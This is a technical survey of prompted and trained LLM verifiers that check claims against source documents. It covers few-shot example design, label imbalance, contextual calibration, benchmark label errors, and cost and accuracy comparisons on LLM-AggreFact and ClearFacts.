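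Most models also became stricter on the 159 ambiguous statements. The change was large where the verdict depended on knowledge from outside the document, with o3-mini's acceptance rate falling from 81% to 44% and o1's from 84% to 53%. Where the ambiguity was about rounding or numerical precision, o1 still accepted 94%, down from 100%. The instruction to use only the document could explain this pattern even if the examples had no effect.

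A stricter standard can raise macro F1 by itself if a verifier was too lenient. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit this explanation. With the zero-shot prompt, it accepted far fewer ambiguous statements than GPT-4o did, so it had less leniency to correct, and it was apparently the only model whose overall score fell. Llama 3.1 8B accepted about nine in ten ambiguous statements with the same prompt and gained more than the other three models in the first table. The Llama result is only suggestive, since a weak model also has more to learn from examples.

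The mix of labels could also have contributed. There were three examples per label, but "not attributable" and "contradictory" both count as rejections, so the examples included two rejections for every acceptance. In the cleaned benchmark, 56% of statements were supported. If models copy the label frequencies in their examples, this mix would make them reject more. The four other sets had the same mix, so comparing the sets can't show whether it had an effect. A direct test would replace some of the rejections with acceptances and keep the instructions the same.

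### What happens when most examples say yes

Ahmad and colleagues directly tested the effect of the mix of labels, though not in a verifier that checks answers against a context. A video model answered questions about short clips, and Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. The judge's prompt contained four solved examples. The verdict was "Yes" or "No", whichever the judge gave the higher probability.

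Two annotators labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and another language model settled their disagreements. By this standard, 113 of the NExT-QA answers and 127 of the MSVD-QA answers were acceptable. The judge assessed the same 400 answers with each set of four examples. The table shows how its acceptance rate and its errors against this standard changed with the examples' labels.

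| Examples (Yes : No) | Dataset | Judge accepts | People accept | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | NExT-QA | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 : 2, first set | NExT-QA | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 : 2, second set | NExT-QA | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 : 1 | NExT-QA | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| 1 : 3 | MSVD-QA | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| 2 : 2, first set | MSVD-QA | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
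| 2 : 2, second set | MSVD-QA | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| 3 : 1 | MSVD-QA | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

With three "Yes" examples and one "No", the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. On NExT-QA, it accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected (76%), compared with 38% to 46% with the other example sets. Using mostly "No" examples had almost no effect on the acceptance rate.

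Balanced examples brought the judge's acceptance rate close to the human rate, but its individual verdicts remained unreliable. On NExT-QA, the judge made 82 and 69 errors with the two balanced sets and 73 with the set skewed towards "Yes". With the balanced sets, false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out in the acceptance rate. Agreement between the judge and people was low in all conditions, with kappa ranging from 0.17 to 0.36.

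Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge leans slightly towards acceptance even without skewed examples. Examples skewed towards "Yes" would then strengthen that lean, while examples skewed towards "No" would first have to cancel it. Their results give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. They could have tested the explanation by recording the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but they didn't.

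The main result comes from only one set of four examples for each direction of skew. The set skewed towards "Yes" also had a different mix of question types, with more about the order of events and fewer about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that accuracy differed too little between question types to explain such a large jump. That is plausible, but a skewed set with the usual mix would have been better evidence. They also used only one judge, a small model.

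In the same study, with one example instead of four, the share of NExT-QA answers that the judge accepted ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% over five draws, a spread of 18 points. These runs used the full test set, and the video model saw the examples too, so some of the spread may come from differences in its answers rather than in the judging. With four examples, the spread was only 4.2 points, excluding the set skewed towards "Yes".

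Seo and colleagues' nine examples had two rejections for every acceptance, but these results suggest that this ratio probably wasn't the main reason for the stricter verdicts. An even stronger skew towards rejection barely changed the 8B judge's acceptance rate. The models and tasks differ, though, so this is weak evidence.

In practice, people are more likely to include too many accepted answers among the examples than too many rejected ones. Ahmad and colleagues point out that people tend to choose examples that illustrate good answers. In a verifier, this skew could lead to more false acceptances, which are usually more harmful than false rejections.

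### How many examples to use

Dikaios and colleagues varied the number of examples from none to 15 in their five small models, using ten random draws for each number. Their results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that a few representative examples generally do as well as many. Of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, eight scored best with eight or more examples, three with two to five, and four with one.

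Adding examples often improved results only slightly. Gemma 2 did best on MNLI with 15 examples, but its macro F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the zero-shot prompt. Mistral's best result on SciTail was 0.728 with two examples, compared with 0.725 with none. Phi-4-mini needed many examples. On MNLI, it gave almost every pair the same label with only a few, but with 15 its macro F1 reached 0.81, up from 0.51 with none. Llama 3.1 did best with one example on all three datasets, and its QNLI score declined as more were added.

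Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, also varied the number of examples when they tested models as annotators. More examples sometimes helped, but the effect depended on the dataset. Since models and datasets differ, it makes sense to start with four or six examples and add more only if tests show a benefit. Every example also lengthens the prompt, but if the examples are the same for every claim, a system can put them first, process them once and reuse the computation.

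Dikaios and colleagues found that when the prompt included only one example, an entailment example gave the best score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were Phi-4-mini on MNLI and Mistral on all three datasets, though Mistral's differences were not statistically significant. The researchers don't know why entailment examples work better, but suggest that these examples may carry more useful information.

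A single example can also distort how often a model uses each label. Dikaios and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance, the share of verdicts that would have to change label to match the true distribution. For Llama 3.2 on MNLI, it was 26% with no example, 28% with an entailment example and 61% with a neutral one. For Gemma 2, it rose from 1% with no example to between 6% and 12% with one. A verifier prompt should therefore include either no examples or at least one of each label.

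### Examples that show the reasoning

An example can give the verdict alone or also explain it. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims*, Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi (2025) compared the two on claims a language model had written from scientific abstracts. The labels were entailment, contradiction and unverifiable, with two examples of each. In one prompt, the examples gave only the labels, and the verifier replied with a label. In the other, each example included a justification, and the verifier had to write one before its label.

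Macro F1 rose from 29.8 to 60.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 62.2 to 73.5 for the 70B version. On a harder batch, where an expert and a language model had initially disagreed about the label, it rose from 20.1 to 35.8 for the 8B model and from 43.1 to 53.5 for the 70B. The second prompt both showed the models justifications and had them write their own, so the gains may come from either change or both.

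Examples without reasoning can make a model less accurate. *MedUPS* (2026) tested models on diagnosing uncommon medical cases. Five examples that gave only the answer lowered accuracy for every open model and for both frontier variants. According to the paper, the examples probably led models to give short answers with too little reasoning. The effect was largest in models that otherwise reasoned the most. Diagnosis is a different task from checking a claim against a context, but the same could happen to a verifier that reasons before its verdict.

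The examples should match the output that the verifier has to produce. If the verifier gives a one-word verdict, the examples need only labels. If it explains its verdict, each example should include a short explanation that points to the words in the context that decide the verdict. Someone should check these explanations, as Seo and colleagues did, because a model may copy faulty reasoning as readily as sound reasoning.

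### Matching the examples to the claims

Examples from the same field as the claim might seem more useful than general ones. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the claims into five fields, such as medicine and engineering, and then gave the verifier examples from the same field. They report that this improved performance further, but their figures are mixed:

| Model and data | General examples | Same field |
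|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first batch | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder batch | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, first batch | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, harder batch | 53.5 | 54.6 |

The differences in macro F1 are all about one point, and the 70B model did worse with examples from the same field when it used a finer set of eight labels. That is a small gain for an extra model call to classify each claim.

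The type of error the examples cover probably matters more than their field. In the harder batch, even with balanced examples from the right field, the verifier correctly labelled 86% of entailed claims but only 24% of unverifiable ones. Only 55% of the claims it labelled as entailed were entailed. It seems to have done worst on claims that the abstract didn't address, which suggests using more of the "not supported" examples for such claims and fewer for obvious contradictions.

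A system can also search a pool of labelled examples for those most similar to each new claim. This is common in few-shot prompting and has some support from research on judging whether documents are relevant to a query. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of seven ways to select examples, whose recommendation was to take many from the query being judged. The comparison used only one small Llama model, and Saha and colleagues consider it impractical to label examples for every query. Doing the same for a verifier would mean labelling several claims for each context, which is realistic for a stable help page but not for fresh search results.

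Similarity search can upset the balance of labels. The four stored claims closest to a new one might all be supported, which would recreate the skew towards "Yes". Taking the two closest supported claims and the two closest unsupported ones avoids this. Similarity search also changes the examples with every claim, so the system can no longer process them once and reuse the result.

Examples that work for one model may not suit another. Saha and colleagues had models extract the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles, using three sets of six examples that differed in document length. On one of their two collections, Llama 3.1 8B had its best macro F1 with the set containing the longest documents, and GPT-4.1-mini with the set containing the shortest. Upgrading a verifier's model is therefore a reason to test its examples again.

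### The order of the examples

The same examples can give different results in a different order. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) showed that order alone could change accuracy by up to 30 points in the models of the time. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that models favoured labels that appeared near the end of the prompt and labels that were common among the examples.

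This is a problem if someone sorts the examples by label. With nine examples in the order supported, contradicted and not enough information, the last six are all rejections. It is safer to mix the labels so that neither end of the list has a run of the same verdict.

Testing a few random orders is enough to show whether a verifier is sensitive to the order of its examples. Trying every order isn't practical, since four examples have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880. Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor Dikaios and colleagues tested whether order mattered. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed within each set so that it couldn't influence their comparison.

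### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues also proposed a correction called contextual calibration. It measures how strongly a prompt favours each label when there is nothing to judge. The program keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the new input with a meaningless string such as "N/A". If *p*_cf is the vector of label probabilities for this content-free input and *p* is the vector for a real input, the corrected scores are

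*q* = softmax(*W p* + *b*), with *W* = diag(*p*_cf)⁻¹ and *b* = 0

Multiplying by *W* divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input. The softmax then turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1 without changing their ranking, so the predicted label is the one with the highest ratio.

Suppose a verifier's examples are skewed towards acceptance, and it gives "supported" a probability of 0.7 and "not supported" 0.3 when both the context and the claim are "N/A". For a real claim, it gives "supported" 0.6 and "not supported" 0.4. Dividing each label's probability for the real claim by its probability for the "N/A" input gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "supported" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "not supported". The corrected verdict is therefore "not supported", because the real claim made "supported" less likely than it was for the "N/A" input.

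The method has a weakness in a verifier because it assumes that a content-free input should give no reason to prefer either label. An empty context supports nothing, so "not supported" is the right verdict for it. Suppose a good verifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.05 and "not supported" 0.95 on the content-free input. For a real claim, it gives "supported" 0.10 and "not supported" 0.90. The corrected scores are 0.10/0.05 = 2 for "supported" and 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.95 for "not supported", so the correction turns a confident rejection into an acceptance.

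The corrected scores are also unsuitable for the cost-based threshold described earlier. In the first example, even if the verifier gave "supported" a probability of 1, the ratios would be 1/0.7 = 1.43 and 0. The softmax would then give "supported" a score of only 0.81, so no claim could reach a threshold of 0.9.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend either balancing the examples or correcting the label probabilities, but they didn't test a correction. For a verifier, balancing is the better place to start because it needs no access to probabilities and also works when the model reasons before its verdict. If the verifier is still too lenient, using labelled claims to adjust its threshold is safer than relying on its response to an empty context.

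### Do newer models still need examples?

Most of the models in these experiments are old by late 2026. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models judged whether 600 answers to very difficult questions agreed with the reference answers. One prompt gave a minimal instruction and no examples, another gave fuller instructions and four examples, and the longest gave still more of both.

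Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the choice of prompt rarely affected it much. However, the detailed prompts reduced the share of errors that were false acceptances by 28.9 percentage points. Changing the model could shift this share by up to 56.1 points. Because the instructions grew along with the examples, the study can't separate their effects, and neither can Seo and colleagues' experiment. The accuracy figure may also be too high, because for most items, the label counted as correct was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge designs had given.

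Omar and colleagues tested whether a model could replace a human annotator without lowering agreement too much, using zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard on 65% of datasets without examples and 80% with them. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 41% to 29% when examples were added, and GPT-5.6 Terra stayed at 41%. Across all pairs of model and dataset, the rate was 37.3% without examples and 35.3% with them. Many of the tasks, such as spotting irony or rating speech, have little in common with verification.

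None of this research shows whether examples improve a current frontier model's verdicts on claims and contexts. It does suggest that a strong model may need examples more to learn how strict to be than to learn the task. A zero-shot prompt with the same instructions is therefore a necessary comparison, and if it does equally well, it is preferable because it is shorter.

### Building and testing a set of examples

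The following procedure combines the results above with some ordinary precautions:

1. Collect claims from the answers that the verifier will have to check, and have two people label them. Discuss the disagreements and decide on a standard, because these borderline cases make the most informative examples.
2. Make pairs of claims about the same context that differ in one detail and have opposite verdicts. The detail could be a date, a number or a word such as "all". Otherwise, a model might associate a verdict with a topic or with the length of a claim.
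3. Include a claim that is true but has no support in the context, so that the model doesn't mistake its own knowledge for evidence. Another way to make unsupported claims is to delete the sentence that supported them, as Seo and colleagues did with whole documents.
4. Include a supported claim that requires a small inference. Without one, the model might accept only claims that repeat the context.
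5. Use equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, and mix their order. If the prompt has two labels for rejection, count them together.
6. If the verifier has to explain its verdicts, write a short explanation for each example and have someone else check it.

A prompt with four examples could look like this. It is an illustration and not a tested template:

```
Decide whether the context supports the whole claim. Use only the context
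and the ordinary meaning of words. Explain briefly, then write [supported]
or [not supported].
```

Context: The Harlan library closes at six on weekdays.
Claim: The Harlan library closes at six on Tuesdays.
Explanation: Tuesday is a weekday.
Verdict: [supported]

Context: The Harlan library closes at six on weekdays.
Claim: The Harlan library closes at six on Saturdays.
Explanation: The context gives no closing time for Saturdays.
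Verdict: [not supported]

Context: Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her
husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel.
Claim: Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911.
Explanation: The context mentions only the 1903 prize.
Verdict: [not supported]

Context: Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her
husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel.
Claim: Marie Curie was married to a Nobel laureate.
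Explanation: Her husband Pierre shared the prize, so he was a laureate.
Verdict: [supported]

Context: {context}
Claim: {claim}
```

The two library claims differ only in the day. Marie Curie did win a second Nobel Prize in 1911, so a model that relied on its memory would accept the third claim. The last claim doesn't repeat the wording of the context, but a careful reader would infer it. A system for medicine leaflets might replace that example with one where the correct answer is to reject a dose the leaflet only implies.

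Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing a few-shot verifier with at least four sets of examples, reporting the average and spread along with a zero-shot result, and checking the verdicts against human labels. Each set should have its own examples and order, but all sets should use the same held-out test claims. Those claims shouldn't come from the same documents as the examples, because a model could then do well by copying the verdict on a similar claim.

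The results should give false acceptances and false rejections separately, because changing the examples can shift errors from one kind to the other without changing accuracy. Small differences between example sets may be due to chance. With 100 unsupported test claims and a true false-acceptance rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points, so sets that score 18% and 22% could easily be equally good. Anyone who picks the best of several sets should measure its error rates again on claims not used to choose it.

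## How accurate prompted verifiers and trained entailment models are

General entailment models, trained on datasets like MNLI, can check claims with much less compute than a prompted large language model, but most of them learned from premises of a sentence or two. Researchers have also trained small models, such as MiniCheck, FactCG and ClearCheck, specifically to compare claims with whole documents.

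Most comparisons of these options use the LLM-AggreFact collection. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced it, combining ten existing datasets of documents and claims with human labels. The claims include summaries of news stories and meetings, sentences from search engines' answers, and Wikipedia sentences with citations. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody deliberately inserted errors. RAGTruth was later added as the eleventh dataset.

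The score is the plain average of the balanced accuracies on each dataset, so small datasets count as much as large ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) counts 29,320 claims in the current test set, including 16,371 from RAGTruth and only 358 from WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset. AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, has 57 unsupported claims, and changing the verdict on one of those claims changes the overall score by 0.08 points.

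The next table gives results from April 2024 on the original ten datasets, with the cost of checking all 13,000 or so test claims.

| Verifier | Kind | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | general entailment | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| FT5-ANLI-L | general entailment | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| SummaC, simpler version | general entailment, sentence by sentence | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9% | $0.85 |
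| AlignScore | several tasks recast as entailment | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | trained for checking documents | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | prompted | | | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | prompted | | | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | prompted | | | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck-FT5 scored within a point of GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. Its advantage over the general entailment models came from its training data. FT5-ANLI-L starts from the same base model, Flan-T5-large, and was trained on more examples, but it scored 13 points lower. SummaC beat both of the larger general models, probably because it compares single sentences, as its entailment model was trained to do.

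Tang and colleagues also tried splitting each single-sentence claim into smaller facts, usually two to four, and checking each one separately. The extra checks weren't worthwhile, because splitting raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4.

### How small models learn to check documents

Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck-FT5 on 21,000 entailment pairs from ANLI and 14,000 synthetic examples made with GPT-4's help, because real errors are slow to collect and label. One of their methods for making synthetic examples starts with a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For example, if the fact were that the Marlow clinic was fifteen years old when its leaflet appeared, one sentence could date the clinic to 2009 and the other could date the leaflet to 2024.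 GPT-4 then writes a document that contains all the sentences and supports the claim, and another that leaves out one sentence and so normally doesn't support it.

The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, a program deletes the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary are still supported. Both methods produce examples in which the same claim has opposite labels because of one sentence in the document. A model can't learn to tell these examples apart by checking whether the claim and the document share a topic.

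In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that claims made this way were still too simple. They used GPT-4o to map the relations in each document and count how many linked relations each claim depended on. Of the claims Tang and colleagues had made from real documents, 71% depended on only one relation. Among the supported claims that language models had written for RAGTruth, the figure was 43% to 51%, depending on the task.

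They therefore built claims from chains of three or four relations. To make unsupported examples, they had a language model delete one of the relations from the document. They also made claims from multi-step question-answering datasets. GPT-4o helped write the examples but didn't choose the labels, which follow from how each example was built. A label can still be wrong if the deletion leaves traces of the relation elsewhere in the document.

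In January 2025, their best model scored 77.2% on eleven datasets, compared with 75.5% for MiniCheck-FT5 and 75.9% for GPT-4o. However, they used labelled claims from each dataset to tune the trained models' thresholds for that dataset. Tuning can make a large difference. The learned version of SummaC scored 62.1% with a fixed threshold in the 2024 tests and 69.8% with tuned thresholds in the 2025 tests, although the 2025 tests also included RAGTruth. The narrow lead over GPT-4o may therefore not hold for a new kind of document without labelled claims.

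### Scores and costs in late 2026

On 15 November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. These models take a question with a fixed set of answers and return probabilities instead of text. Bespoke Labs' 27-billion-parameter nimble-v4-max led with 79.45%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef with 79.0%.

Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.51% that month for GauntletScore, which combines three models. Two decision models read every claim, and the system consults a general frontier model unless both confidently accept the claim. Its lead is only 0.06 points, less than a single verdict on AggreFact-CNN can change the score, and Hobbs and Hinson describe the two systems as statistically indistinguishable. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before running the test and published every verdict, so anyone can recompute the score.

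With a single prompt, the frontier model scored 79.6% on 2,992 of the test claims, against 80.0% for the full system. That difference could easily be chance. The combination was more useful for finding claims that were safe to accept. Both decision models confidently accepted 5,911 claims, a fifth of the test set, and 98.7% of these were supported.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on 495 claims, 45 from each dataset. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8%, and Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, scored 73.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's, so the test doesn't show which is more accurate. Checking a thousand claims cost $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and less than five cents with Jev.

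These scores shouldn't be compared with the leaderboard. Jev has 78.7% there, over five points more than in this test, which used a small sample from the development data and its own prompt. GPT-6 Astra's score is probably low for similar reasons. The prompt also forbade reasoning in the reply, and at the low effort setting no hidden reasoning was reported for 407 of the 495 claims. A higher setting raised the score by only 0.3 points, but nobody tested a prompt that encouraged reasoning. Both Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells claim verification and uses these two models.

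In 2024, checking a thousand claims cost about $8 with GPT-4 and two cents with MiniCheck-FT5. Checking a claim with a frontier model therefore costs about as much now as it did then, and a small model is still hundreds of times cheaper. Either is affordable for a system that checks a few hundred answers a day, but the difference matters for systems that check millions of claims.

### Verifiers with equal scores make different errors

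Balanced accuracy does not show whether a verifier is lenient or strict. The next table gives both error rates, averaged over the eleven datasets, for the 2,992 claims in Hobbs and Hinson's sample.

| Verifier, November 2026 | Balanced accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 78.7% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Decision model B | 77.8% | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Frontier model | 79.6% | 20.5% | 20.3% |
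| GauntletScore | 80.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |

The decision models accepted a third of the unsupported claims. The frontier model accepted a fifth, but it rejected twice as many supported claims as the decision models did.

Do Rosario and Atef found the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev 23%, a difference too large to put down to chance. Their figures also imply that GPT-6 Astra rejected 27% of the supported claims and Jev 18%. Frontier models may therefore accept fewer unsupported claims because they require more evidence, not necessarily because they are better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Raising a decision model's threshold would also make it accept fewer unsupported claims.

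One compromise is to send the more expensive model only the claims that the cheaper one is unsure about. Do Rosario and Atef simulated this with about 30% of claims going to GPT-6 Astra. The cost fell to $2.92 per thousand and balanced accuracy was 74.1%, but 19% of unsupported claims still passed. Sending a similar share at random gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, and a sample of 495 claims is too small to establish that difference. Jev's probabilities were good at separating supported from unsupported claims but only moderately good at identifying its mistakes.

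The trade-off between the two errors also varies from one kind of text to another. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five verifiers. Two of them, GPT-4 Turbo and a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, the two had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while for MiniCheck these percentages were nearly swapped. On five of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one of the two models were rejected by both. Someone reading the rejected claims to diagnose a system would therefore see quite different problems depending on the verifier.

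All five verifiers seemed to rely on wording shared between the claim and the document. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their word pairs from the document. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different words. The invented starting date in the Marlow answer is typical of the errors they might miss, because nearly everything else in the answer repeats the context.

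Small models often can't read a long document whole. To measure the effect, Godbole and Jia had MiniCheck read documents in 500-token chunks and kept the most favourable verdict. MiniCheck accepted claims about 6% less often this way than when it read the whole document. The verdict changed most often when the words of a claim were spread over several chunks, so that no single chunk contained all the evidence.

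### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly, even though language models improved a lot over the same period. On ExpertQA, scores have hardly changed. GPT-4 scored 59.2% in April 2024, and the six best published systems scored between 59.0% and 60.6% in November 2026. ExpertQA's claims may be unusually hard, but problems with its labels are also part of the reason.

In 2025, Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels in their collection of 1,749 claims, most of them from LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked every claim, and at least one disagreed with the human label in about 40% of cases. Other models, acting as judges, graded the reasoning behind each verdict that differed from the label. The researchers kept 344 claims for which all three judges had accepted the reasoning, and two of the researchers reviewed each one, taking about four minutes per claim.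 Their answers matched only 52% of the time at first, so they reviewed 171 cases again.

They concluded that 117 of the 344 labels were wrong and that 159 claims were ambiguous. The verifier was clearly mistaken in only 68 cases. They corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims to make a benchmark called ClearFacts, and put the ambiguous claims in a separate set called GrayFacts. They sorted the ambiguity into four kinds:

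| Source of ambiguity | Share of GrayFacts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or indirect information in the document | 37.7% | The document calls a photographer "Richardson", and the claim calls him Terry Richardson. |
| Wording with several meanings | 29.6% | "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" may or may not count as an apology. |
| Knowledge from outside the document | 20.1% | The claim says "Red Devils" where the document says "United". |
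| Numerical precision | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198". |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these. Most people would accept the claim about weight, and a verifier that accepts it has not made an error, but it would still be marked wrong if the dataset's label were "not supported".

The cleaning changed the ranking of verifiers. Among nine models tested without examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 also overtook it. The new ranking is not very precise either, since the fourth-place model scored 81.7 and the sixth-place model scored 81.2, the same as MiniCheck.

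A serious objection to this result is that the researchers re-examined only labels that at least one of four language models disagreed with. Almost every correction therefore moved a label towards a language model's verdict, and wrong labels that all four models agreed with were never checked. The reviewers also read a model's reasoning before deciding, which could have swayed them. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid favouring them, but the ranking still included close relatives such as o1, which comes from the same company as o3-mini. Similar models tend to make similar judgements, so the cleaning probably helped these relatives more than it helped MiniCheck.

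The scores on GrayFacts show how strong this selection is. With the original labels, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, compared with 13.5 for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and 30.9 for MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous claims. A simpler explanation is that a claim could enter GrayFacts only if a strong language model had disagreed with its label. Other strong models would then disagree with the label too, so a low score is weak evidence about their ability.

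Some of the original labels were still wrong. Two people agreed on each correction, and some of the errors are obvious once pointed out. To settle the matter, people would need to review a random sample of claims, including ones where every model agreed with the label, without seeing any model's reasoning. Seo and colleagues say preliminary checks suggested that their procedure missed few bad labels. They also warn that the combined 16% rate of wrong or ambiguous labels doesn't apply to the full datasets, because they had filtered the claims and balanced the labels beforehand.

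The problems were concentrated in certain datasets. Cleaning reduced the number of unsupported claims from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. On the cleaned ExpertQA claims, o1 reached a macro F1 of 83.8, far above the roughly 60% that every system gets on the leaderboard. However, the filtering had also made the claims easier to judge.

GauntletScore also had its largest lead on AggreFact-CNN, scoring 76.5% against 70.1% for the next best system. Some of that lead may come from agreeing with mistaken labels. However, an AI reviewed 15 claims that GauntletScore got right and one of its decision models got wrong. It found that eight depended on a single wrong detail in a summary of several sentences, and those details look like real errors in the summaries.

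### Claims that take several steps

MiniCheck's weakness is clearest on claims that combine several facts. The next table shows 2025 macro F1 scores on three parts of ClearFacts, including HoVer's multi-document claims and CoverBench's tables and other structured data.

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 86.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 |
| ClearCheck, 8 billion parameters | 87.1 | 84.3 | 67.9 |
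| o1, no examples | 85.4 | 84.6 | 81.9 |
| o1, nine examples | 90.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |

MiniCheck did slightly better than o1 prompted without examples on the LLM-AggreFact claims, but 22 points worse on CoverBench. A company checking short answers against help pages might never notice the difference, but one checking statements about financial tables would.

Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck to narrow this gap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the verdicts and reasoning of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on 57,000 entailment pairs from ANLI and 25,200 of the synthetic multi-step claims from Wikipedia described earlier. ClearCheck nearly matched o1 prompted without examples on HoVer but scored 14 points lower than o1 on CoverBench.

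The larger Llama was also one of the four models that helped select labels for review, so ClearFacts might overstate the accuracy of a model trained to imitate it. But ClearCheck also beat MiniCheck on the original labels, by 6.1 points on HoVer and 6.5 on CoverBench. HoVer is also based on Wikipedia, so part of the gain there may come from the similarity between the training and test claims.

The multi-step claims weren't enough to improve the model by themselves. A version trained only on ANLI had an overall macro F1 of 81.1 when it gave its verdict directly, compared with 83.8 for ClearCheck. When Seo and colleagues kept the multi-step claims but trained the model only to give verdicts, without reasoning, it scored 80.9. Learning to write out the reasoning apparently helped the model use the new examples, even though ClearCheck did no better when it reasoned before a verdict than when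 it answered directly.

A correct verdict on a multi-step claim doesn't prove that the verifier combined the facts. Lei and colleagues tested this with supported claims from WiCE that need at least two sentences of evidence. They removed a necessary sentence from the document, so that the claim was no longer fully supported, and checked whether the verifier changed its verdict. Their best model rejected only 45% of the claims it had accepted with the full document, and a MiniCheck model with the same base rejected 38%.

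People find such claims difficult too. In 2024, Sanyal and colleagues compared people with language models on premises of several sentences. The models did better when a claim required several inferences across a long text, while people did better at simple deductions. The best models have presumably moved further ahead on long chains of inference since then. Human labels are therefore a less reliable standard for the claims that separate strong verifiers from weak ones.

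### What strong verifiers still miss

Among the 68 clear mistakes by large models that Seo and colleagues found, the most common cause was missing a fine detail of the claim (32 mistakes, or 47.1%). For example, one claim described a racing manager as the youngest son of Romulus Kolles. GPT-4o confirmed that he was a son and accepted the claim without checking whether he was the youngest.

Another 25 mistakes (36.8%) came from misreading the evidence. In one example, the article called a lion "the hunter" and described a photographer who crept up on it and alerted it with the click of his camera. The claim said the sound alerted the lion to the hunter's presence. o3-mini took "the hunter" to mean the photographer and accepted the claim.

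Six mistakes (8.8%) were overgeneralisations, such as inferring from the words "motion carries" that a council vote was unanimous. The last five (7.3%) involved numbers. In one of them, GPT-4o rejected a correct figure from a vaccine trial because it counted 13 vaccinated patients when there were 14.

These shares come from few cases and probably don't describe verifiers' errors in general. The researchers reviewed only verdicts whose reasoning had convinced three judges, which excluded most careless or incoherent reasoning and left persuasive mistakes. Those mistakes matter most when the verifier's explanation is read by a person, who can easily approve a fluent explanation that leaves out one part of the claim.

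### Ranking models with imperfect verifiers

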